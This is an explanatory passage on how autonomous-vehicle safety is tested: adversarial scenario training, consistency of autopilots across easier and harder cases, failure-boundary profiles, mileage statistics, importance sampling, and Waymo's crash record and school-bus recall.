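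Zeng and colleagues checked normal driving in closed loop. They retrained Diffusion Planner with different additions to its original data and tested each version on 616 dangerous scenes and on 559 originals of those scenes.

| Added to the training data | Fails dangerous scenes | Fails unaltered scenes | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Unaltered scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 |
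| Generated attacks | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 |
| Attacks, with a 1.5-second gap to the other car | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 |
| The same, with harder braking | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 |

The last column is in percentage points of the distance the human driver covered. The version in the first row probably looks somewhat worse than it is, because Zeng and colleagues chose the dangerous scenes partly by where it failed or nearly failed. The other rows do not have this problem.

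The attacks alone helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the example responses, in which the ego vehicle kept a gap of at least 1.5 seconds once the attack had begun. The planner learned to keep its distance, which made it slower, but safer in both sets of scenes. On 60 ordinary nuPlan drives, its failure rate did not change and it covered almost the same distance as before. Poorly made attacks can do harm. When Zeng and colleagues used 101 scenes from a weaker generator, failures in the dangerous scenes rose to 45.0%.

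## Does passing a hard test mean passing easier ones?

Nobody can test a car in every possible gap in traffic, so in critical testing, testers assume that if a car merges safely into the smallest gap it can physically manage, it can also handle larger ones. Li and colleagues built CCTest on this assumption in 2024 and wrote that any well-designed autopilot must satisfy it. A year later they checked eight open-source autopilots and found that five did not satisfy it.

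### Two properties behind the shortcut

CCTest's ranking of cases by difficulty is based on what a car could do. A car that crosses safely in front of a vehicle 25 metres away could make the same movements when the vehicle is 50 metres away, but it might not. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it passes every case easier than one it has passed.

The second property, determinacy, concerns the stages of a single manoeuvre. Suppose a car passes through states q₀, q₁ and so on up to qₙ. If testers restart the car at one of these states, qᵢ, with the surrounding traffic as it was at that moment, a determinate autopilot drives through the same remaining states, qᵢ to qₙ. So if it passed the whole manoeuvre, it also passes from every point along the way.

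A car that always brakes at the same rate is determinate. At 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and after the first 50 metres it has slowed to 20 m/s. If it instead starts braking at 20 m/s, it stops in 40 metres, the same distance it had left in the first case.

Together, the two properties would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. CCTest describes a merge with four numbers: the ego vehicle's speed, its distance from the merge point, the gap to the approaching car and the length of free road ahead. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 cases. If the autopilot is rational, testers need only the smallest safe gap and the shortest safe stretch of road for each speed and starting distance, which leaves 400 cases. If it is also determinate, they need only the longest starting distance for each speed, which leaves 20.

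### Eight autopilots

Li and colleagues searched the CCTest results for failures in cases easier than one the same autopilot had passed. To check determinacy, they compared how a car braked or accelerated over a whole manoeuvre with how it did so when it began partway through. Each percentage in the table is a share of the test cases in that situation.

| Autopilot | Type | Unsafe in a case easier than one it passed | Determinate when braking | Determinate when accelerating |
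|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% of lane changes | No | No |
| Autoware | Modular | None found | No | No |
| CARLA | Modular | None found | No | No |
| LGSVL | Modular | None found | Yes | No |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes | No | No |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% at traffic lights | No | No |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% of merges | No | No |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% of merges | No | No |

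A rational autopilot's results are predictable, but they can still be poor. LGSVL's autopilot failed 31.5% of its merging cases and every traffic-light case, yet no result contradicts the assumption that it is rational. Its merging failures occurred where it switched from waiting to going, which is where CCTest concentrates its tests.

Li and colleagues also compared cases that should be equally hard. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the testers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car made the merge no harder. In their earlier work, some autopilots passed a case and then failed the same arrangement of vehicles after the testers rotated it on the map.

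### A pass that does not survive a restart

The autopilot supplied with CARLA gives the clearest example of a failure of determinacy:

1. The car approaches a yield sign at 5.0 m/s and is 11.05 metres from the junction. Another car with right of way is 27.6 metres away, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road 12.6 metres beyond.
2. The car accelerates, crosses ahead of the other car and stops in time. It passes the test.
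3. During this run, after 2.7 metres, the car was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away.
4. The testers start a new run from that state. The car now accelerates more gently, is still in the junction when the other car arrives, and collides with it.

Braking showed the same problem. When Apollo brakes from 30 m/s, it passes through 27.5 m/s before stopping. If it instead starts braking at 27.5 m/s, it needs 26.0 metres more to stop than it did after slowing to that speed in the first run. For Autoware, the difference is 22.1 metres.

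These results depend partly on what counts as the same state. The car that started at 30 m/s was already braking hard when it reached 27.5 m/s, and the other was not. An autopilot that builds up its braking gradually, perhaps for comfort, could therefore produce a difference of 26 metres, which a car at 27.5 m/s covers in just under a second. A restart may also clear data the software had stored from the previous seconds. Still, real cars reach the same speed and position in different ways, so testers can't assume that a car that passes in one case will pass in the others.

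### What five runs can show

The definition of rationality treats each case as either passed or failed, but the same case can end differently from one run to the next, which is why Li and colleagues ran each case five times. A system that fails 20% of the time still has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five runs. Testers would need 14 runs of that system to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 95% confidence, five passes in a row rule out only failure rates above 45%.

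Chance can also make a consistent autopilot look inconsistent. Suppose it fails 20% of the time in both a hard case and an easy one. If each case is run five times, the autopilot will pass every hard run but fail at least one easy run in about 22% of comparisons.

Some of InterFuser's failures on easier tests look unrelated to difficulty. In merges from a standstill with gaps of at least 15 metres and at least 40 metres of free road, it was tested on 78 cases, five times each, and had four accidents, each in a different case. Li and colleagues consider these accidents abnormal because InterFuser had passed harder cases in all five runs. But a car that crashes in 1% of runs regardless of difficulty would be expected to crash at least once in about four of the 78 cases. The accidents also had little to do with judging the gap, because InterFuser had already merged when the car behind, driven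 by a copy of InterFuser, failed to stop.

One of InterFuser's lane-change failures is much harder to explain by chance. With a gap of zero, it waited safely in every run when the free road was between 40 and 320 metres long. At 360 metres it hit the other car in all five runs, and at 400 metres it waited safely. If its true crash rate at 360 metres were 10%, the chance of crashing in all five runs would be 1 in 100,000.

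### When failures are scattered

If failures are scattered among the easier cases, passing every test at the boundary provides little evidence about the rest. Suppose a car passes all 20 of the hardest feasible merges but fails 1% of the easier ones in no obvious pattern. The 20 passes are valid results for those merges, but they don't support the broader claim that the car can merge.

A coverage count doesn't help much either. Suppose a tester divides gaps of up to 40 metres into eight equal bands and runs one randomly chosen case in each. Coverage is 100%, but if the car fails only within a 1-metre stretch of one band, the tester has a four in five chance of missing the fault. MILE's merging fault in the CARLA comparison was nearly this narrow. In the turning tests, planners passed some turns from one starting position and failed them from another half a metre away.

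Zhao and colleagues found that scenario testing has an advantage over ordinary mileage when a bug is confined to one rare type of scenario. Scattered failures also remove that advantage. Failures found at the boundary remain just as informative, but passes no longer support a general claim.

### Measuring where failure begins

Testers can also run the easier cases. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, vary one measured quantity, such as the width of a corridor, and keep the rest of the scene the same. At each value they estimate two probabilities. Commitment is the probability that the agent tries to get through, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. Plotting each probability against the measured quantity gives a curve. The point where each curve crosses one half is a failure boundary, and the two curves together are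 a failure-boundary profile.

To each set of results they fit the curve

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))),

where x* is the boundary and β sets how sharply behaviour changes there. They tested seven driving agents in CARLA, usually with three runs at each value. In one scene, two parked cars leave a corridor of between 3.64 metres and nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues class widths below 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a margin.

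They also calculate decision accuracy, which is the average of the share of passable cases that the agent passes cleanly and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. An agent that always stops gets 0.50. The table gives average scores over three sets of scenes, then results from the corridor alone. The expert is a rule-based program that receives objects' true positions, and LEAD is the planner from the work-zone tests.

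| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy | Usually tries from | Usually clean from | Stops when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| LEAD | 75.5 | 0.60 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | Any width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |
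| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | Any width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |

LEAD and BridgeDrive have similar driving scores, but LEAD stops at a blocked corridor and BridgeDrive drives into it, once pushing a parked car 55 metres. At the widths where the corridor is blocked, SimLingo has the highest driving score, 52.2, while the agents that always stop score between 37.8 and 40.6. CARLA's scoring formula takes off 40% for hitting a vehicle, but a car that stops loses credit for the rest of the route.

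When Bulat and colleagues changed their safety margins, only the middle of the decision-accuracy ranking changed order.

### Profiles that go up and down

In the corridor, most agents' behavior is roughly consistent with rationality. They do much worse when turning left across oncoming traffic, where LEAD, SimLingo and BridgeDrive collided at long gaps as well as short ones. The fitted boundary for LEAD is 2.87 seconds when traffic speed varies, but its 95% interval runs from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds. The fitted curve can only rise steadily, which partly builds in the pattern it is meant to measure, so a single boundary means little when the results go up and down.

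In an even stranger case, a vending machine and two bins stood at the side of an open road. LEAD did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including at the settings where nothing stuck out into its lane. It passed cleanly every time only at the deepest setting, with objects 1.09 metres into its path. A tester who had tried only that hardest setting would have concluded that LEAD could handle the easier ones too.

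Results don't carry over well between scenes either. SimLingo usually passes cleanly between street barriers and a vending machine when the corridor is at least 2.44 metres wide, but it needs almost a metre more between parked cars. HiP-AD is the best camera-based agent between the parked cars but the worst of all agents between the barriers.

Three runs per setting can miss failures, since an agent that fails 20% of the time passes all three about half the time. Repeats with the same random seed can also end differently. Five runs of one case produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged.

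### A robot that learned not to stop

Bulat and colleagues used the same method on X-Mobility, a learned navigation program for a warehouse robot. The robot is about half a metre wide and faces a gap with a free aisle next to it. They ran the test five times at each gap width, from 2.5 metres down to nothing. This simulator repeats runs exactly, so any variation between runs at the same width comes from the navigation program.

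X-Mobility usually passed cleanly only when the gap was at least 0.90 metres wide between two slabs, 1.50 metres between stacks of cartons, and 2.25 metres between carts and pallets. When the gap was blocked, it stopped in all 15 runs with cartons but never in the other two scenes.

The researchers then retrained the whole network on examples from the slab and pallet scenes. Clean passes through passable gaps rose from 40 of 115 to all 115, including those in the carton scene, which it had not trained on. But the robot no longer stopped at any blocked gap, and all 15 blocked-gap runs in the carton scene ended in contact.

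The warehouse test has no equivalent of the driving score, but any score that counted only successful passages would be perfect. Even decision accuracy rose, from 0.34 to 0.50, so the robot's decline appears only in the separate results for blocked gaps.

### Can designers build in consistency?

Li and colleagues recommend that designers make autopilots rational and determinate from the outset. For braking and acceleration, they propose calculating each new state from the current one with the same rule at every step, so that a restart changes nothing. They doubt that anyone can show that an autopilot without these two properties meets the reliability they consider necessary, around one failure in 100 million hours.

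They have no similar method for making learned systems rational, and find it hard to imagine how designers could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end network. Training rewards good behaviour in the training examples, but doesn't require a car that can handle a small gap to handle a larger one. Adding rules afterwards may not be enough, since InterFuser violated rationality despite its separate safety module.

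Determinacy can also conflict with good driving. A car that has just detected a child walking behind a parked bus should slow down more than one that arrives a second later and detects only the bus. A rule based only on the visible scene would treat both cars the same. Designers could include the car's memory in its state, but testers would then have to cover different memories as well as different speeds and distances.

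Developers of learned systems can at least measure consistency again after each round of training, as Bulat and colleagues did with the warehouse robot. Producing one full set of profiles for their seven driving agents takes about 220 hours on a single graphics card.

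## Can failures in targeted tests be turned into a rate of failure on the road?

Testers can turn failures in targeted tests into a rate of failure on the road if they know how often each dangerous situation arises in traffic and if the tests include every important kind of failure. Researchers have estimated crash rates this way with hundreds or thousands of times fewer tests than ordinary simulated traffic would need. But they have checked these estimates against other simulations, not real roads.

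### How many miles does it take?

The direct way to measure a crash rate is to drive and count the crashes, but measuring a death rate this way takes an enormous number of miles. If a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

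In 2013, 1.09 people died in US motor vehicle crashes for every 100 million miles driven. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a car ten times safer than the average human driver has a 26% chance of failing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of passing. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

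Other questions take even more driving:

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if the car is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

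The mileage in the last row gives testers an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths would be 50%. If the car were 5% safer, testers would need 215 billion miles.

These figures are somewhat low because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Only a company with a large driverless fleet, such as Waymo, can collect this many miles, and only after putting the cars on the road.

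Developers have some evidence about a car's safety before it starts driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, favors asking how much the miles add to that evidence. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or three times more dangerous, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. An engineer who was 90% sure the car was safer should now be 98% sure, but one who was 50% sure should be only 83% sure. The post acknowledges that the conclusion still depends heavily on what people believed beforehand.

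### From failures per test to crashes per mile

Li and colleagues cite the figure of 11 billion miles as a reason to concentrate on critical tests. But a car can fail a much larger share of these tests than of ordinary trips, as the hidden-van example showed. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated the same car in ordinary traffic and in traffic where other vehicles sometimes attacked it. The car crashed 20,000 times as often in the tests with attacks (0.32% of them) as in the ordinary ones (0.000016%).

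To get a failure rate per mile, testers have to multiply the failure rate in each situation by its exposure, which is how often the car meets that situation per mile. Suppose a car meets a hard cut-in once per 100,000 miles and crashes in 2% of tests of that situation. In 100 million miles it would meet 1,000 hard cut-ins and crash in 20 of them. If hard cut-ins really happen once per 10,000 miles, the car would crash 200 times, because the exposure estimate was ten times too low.

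The test results are also uncertain. If the 2% comes from two crashes in 100 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. Even with perfect exposure data, the estimate would range from 2 to 70 crashes. The tested cut-ins must also have the same mix of distances and speeds as the real ones.

Exposure also depends partly on how the car drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car can meet fewer cut-ins by not staying in other drivers' blind spots. Exposure figures measured on human drivers may therefore be wrong for a driverless car.

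For the total crash rate, testers add up exposure times failure rate over all situations. Any situation missing from the list counts as zero.

### Importance sampling

A simulator with realistic traffic can supply the exposure figures automatically, but dangerous situations are as rare in it as on the road. Importance sampling makes them more common and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real traffic, and f(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The overall crash probability is

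P = Σ p(x) f(x).

If the tester instead draws cases with probabilities q(x), one can write the same sum as

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

So each crash in the test gets a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This weight is the crash's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. The average of the weighted results estimates P.

In the cut-in example, one mile in 100,000 contains a hard cut-in. Suppose the tester puts a hard cut-in into half of the test miles, and the car crashes only in those miles. Each crash then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002.

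| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated miles | 500 million | 10,000 |
| Hard cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Estimated crashes per 100 million miles | 20 | 20 |

Both methods have about the same statistical precision, because both are based on 100 crashes. Importance sampling needs 50,000 times fewer miles.

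Engineers also use this method in aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that measuring an event with a probability of one in a billion would take billions of ordinary simulated encounters. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to cars changing lanes.

The variance of the estimate falls when the tester draws crashes much more often than they happen in reality, because the result is then an average of many small weights. The variance would be zero if the tester drew only cases that end in a crash, in proportion to their real probability, since every weight would then equal P. But *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that the tester would already have to know P to build this sampler.

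### When the sampler misses a failure

The method goes wrong when the sampler makes some crashes rarer than they are in reality. Suppose the car in the example also crashes whenever it meets a fallen ladder, which it does once in 10 million miles. Its true rate is then 30 crashes per 100 million miles, 20 from cut-ins and 10 from ladders. The sampler concentrates on cut-ins and draws a ladder only once in a billion miles, so each ladder crash has a weight of 100.

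A study of 10,000 simulated miles will almost certainly not include a ladder. Its estimate will then be about 20 crashes per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 24, which doesn't contain the true rate. About one study in 100,000 would include a ladder, and its estimate would jump to a million. The average estimate over all possible studies is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is too low.

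If the sampler never draws ladders, even the average is wrong. Feng and colleagues state that an unbiased estimate requires the sampler to give some chance to every case that can occur in traffic and end in a crash. The results don't show when a case is missing, because the confidence interval depends only on the crashes that did occur. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore recommends a mixture of samplers that covers every separate cluster of dangerous cases, though someone has to find those clusters first.

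An estimate of the failure rate can still be accurate when the model used to produce it misses some failures. In a cruise-control example in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the learned model of where the car fails left out some failures, but the estimate still converged quickly on the true probability. That probability was 0.845%, high enough to check with ordinary samples.

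Long simulations cause another problem, because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions. Suppose a sampler alters 100 decisions, and each has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight of a drive is then 1, but a typical drive has a weight of less than one millionth, so a few drives with huge weights determine the result.

### Subset simulation and adaptive stress testing

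Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare crash through a series of less rare steps. Testers run 1,000 simulations of ordinary traffic and keep the 100 with the shortest time to collision. They make small random changes to these to get 1,000 new cases, all at least as dangerous as the least dangerous of the 100 and with the same relative frequencies as in ordinary traffic. They then keep the most dangerous 100 again and repeat the process. Each round keeps one case in ten, so if 30% of the cases crash after six rounds, the crash probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. This takes about 7,000 simulations, whereas ordinary sampling would need 100 million to produce 30 crashes.

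The method depends on a measure that shows danger building up. If a car swerves off an empty road because of a shadow, its time to collision with other vehicles gives no warning, and the early rounds may discard the cases that would have led to the crash.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way to make the car crash. The program that controls the surroundings is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for using improbable events. An engineer can use the result to decide what to fix first, but the probability of that one crash isn't a crash rate, because the car can crash in other ways. If the most likely sequence of events has a probability of one in a billion, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 10 billion, the total probability is about 1,000 times that of the most likely sequence.

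### Accelerated tests in simulation and on test tracks

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the weights under control by changing as little of the traffic as possible. The test uses a simulated motorway built from recorded driving in Michigan. At every step, a program takes each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle and multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. The program adds up these products for each vehicle, selects the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All other vehicles drive naturally. The program altered only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

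The testers don't know how the car will react, so the program uses a simple driver model to predict its reactions. To limit the harm from wrong predictions, the selected vehicle still follows its natural behaviour with probability ε. No single altered manoeuvre can then have a weight above 1/ε, which is 2 if ε is one half.

The 2023 study replaced the hand-written rule for how often the selected vehicle attacks with a neural network. The researchers trained it only on the moments that could affect a crash, discarding over 99% of the time steps.

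Both studies counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. Ordinary sampling reaches that precision after about 30 crashes.

| Experiment | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based car, motorway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, learned car, motorway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
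| 2023, motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The simulated results have good support. For the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests and 3.15 million accelerated ones on the same simulated car. After weighting, the accelerated tests gave the same rate for each type of crash, within the precision of the estimates, and similar impact speeds and near misses. The 2021 study also found matching rates for all five crash types it distinguished.

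The speed-ups are rough estimates. Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 test of the learned car ten times for each of three values of ε, and the average number of tests needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400. That implies speed-ups of 15,000 to 62,000 times. Part of the variation may come from stopping each run as soon as its estimate looks precise, since an estimate can look precise only because the run hasn't yet drawn a crash with a large weight.

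In the 2023 study, a sampler also missed crashes in practice. During training, the network was penalised for crashes with large weights, because they make the estimate less precise, but not for tests without a crash. When the network generated its own training data, it could therefore increase its reward by no longer producing the crashes with large weights. The number of crashes rose during training, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate was too low. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. They could recognise the error because they already knew the correct rate from ordinary simulation, but testers of a very safe car would not know that rate.

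On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among simulated vehicles and received their positions by radio, so the tests did not measure how well it detects other vehicles. The speed-ups of over 100,000 times are less certain than the others. The researchers used a simplified traffic model to keep the number of laps manageable, and nobody could check the result by driving 25 million laps of a 4 km track.

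### A crash rate for an open-source autopilot

The most complete recent attempt is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Liu, Wang and colleagues put Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the Autoware autopilot, through both targeted tests and a test that estimates its crash rate. They used a simulated copy of a test track with six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts.

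The targeted part covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic. The testers choose cases by how hard a human driver would have to brake, with more cases at the difficult end. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing, it hit them in 79% of cases.

Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level of 95% to each skill that a car passes. But they assume that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones. Most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues checked were not that consistent, so the 95% figure may be too high.

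To estimate the crash rate, the researchers ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps in traffic with importance sampling. The weighted result was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found faults they had not looked for. In one, Autoware changed its path to avoid a vehicle entering a small roundabout and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The developers have since fixed this fault.

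A crash rate this high can be estimated without accelerating the testing much. Autoware would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, which is enough to estimate the rate to within 30%. The method would be far more useful for a car that crashes once in a million miles, but its estimates are also harder to check at that rate.

The realism of the traffic is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues make the simulated human drivers occasionally overlook nearby vehicles, and they adjust how often this happens until the crashes match real statistics. This is partly why the simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match doesn't show that people would behave the same way around a driverless car, particularly one that stops unexpectedly. Autoware also received the exact positions of all other vehicles, so the estimate leaves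 out crashes caused by poor perception.

### Using simulation to save real tests

Another line of work keeps real driving as the standard and uses simulation to reduce how much of it testers need. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run some of the same situations both on the road and in a simulator, then run many more in the simulator alone. If F is the real result and G the simulated one, their estimate is

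average of (F − βG) over the paired runs + β × average of G over the extra simulated runs,

where β is a number chosen to minimise the variance. The simulator may be consistently too optimistic, because the paired runs correct for this.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With plenty of extra simulations, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. At a correlation of 0.9, testers need about a fifth as many real runs for the same precision, but at 0.5 they still need three quarters as many.

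This works for quantities that vary in every run, such as the shortest time to collision. It helps much less with deaths, because if no one dies in the paired runs, testers can't measure how well simulated deaths predict real ones. Luo and colleagues note that measuring rare, extreme outcomes is essential but not the aim of their method. *X4Val* (2026) uses a related approach to predict how a planner would perform in Germany after limited testing there, but it also measures average error, the distance from a recorded path.

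Importance sampling has spread beyond vehicles. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and has separate reference estimates for all of them.

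## How do road records and safety approval use both kinds of evidence?

Waymo has driven enough miles without a human at the wheel to count its crashes instead of estimating them from simulation. Its road record works like an aggregate benchmark because it averages everything the cars did into a few rates. By those rates, the cars are much safer than the average human driver. But the crash rates did not reflect that, over the same period, the cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

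### 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of an average human driver covering the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
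|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough. At the 2013 US rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of ordinary driving.

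The reduction also varies widely by crash type. The benchmark predicts 241 airbag-deploying collisions between vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 12. It had no airbag-deploying crashes involving only its own car, against an expected 54. It had 34 front-to-rear crashes against an expected 57, a reduction of only 41%. These counts don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

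Waymo calculates a human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of the distance people drive in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then weights that rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose a county's centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles and its suburbs have 2. If a tenth of human driving is in the centre, the county's average is 2.4. If half of Waymo's driving is there, the right benchmark for Waymo is 4.

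The comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human benchmark, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's count. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles with the lower figure would overstate how dangerous its cars are, relative to human drivers, by a factor of about 1.7.

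Police never learn of many crashes involving human drivers, while Waymo has to report even minor contacts to NHTSA. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

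The percentages are harder to compare between cities:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the percentage reduction relative to the human benchmark was smaller in Phoenix. The human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three between cities, while Waymo's own rate varies by a factor of less than two. A large percentage reduction in a city may therefore mean that people crash a lot there, or that the police record more of their crashes.

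### Who has checked the comparison?

Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. The most recent of the three papers Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Waymo also publishes its mileage, the benchmark counts and a list of the crashes it included. Outsiders can look up those crashes in NHTSA's files and repeat the calculation, though the mileage comes from Waymo.

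The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate check that uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Like the police-report check, it is not fully independent of Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage, at least in the claims data.

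Waymo's comparison still doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Some of Waymo's miles are also driven without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. These empty miles can't account for much of the reduction in injuries, because the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

The choice of which human drivers to compare the cars with matters more. The benchmark is the average crash rate of all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Waymo instead compares its system with a model of an attentive driver in scenario tests.

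The record also pools all of Waymo's software releases. Suppose one release has twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drives two million miles a week for two months. It would cover about 17 million miles and add about 11 crashes to a total of roughly 183, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### The cars that stopped and then drove on

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had probably been similar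 incidents.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has long included features that keep the car from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Each function was sensible on its own, but together they sometimes led the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car illegally drove on to clear the way.

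Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles to formally report the software fault it had already tried to fix. The filing lists 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

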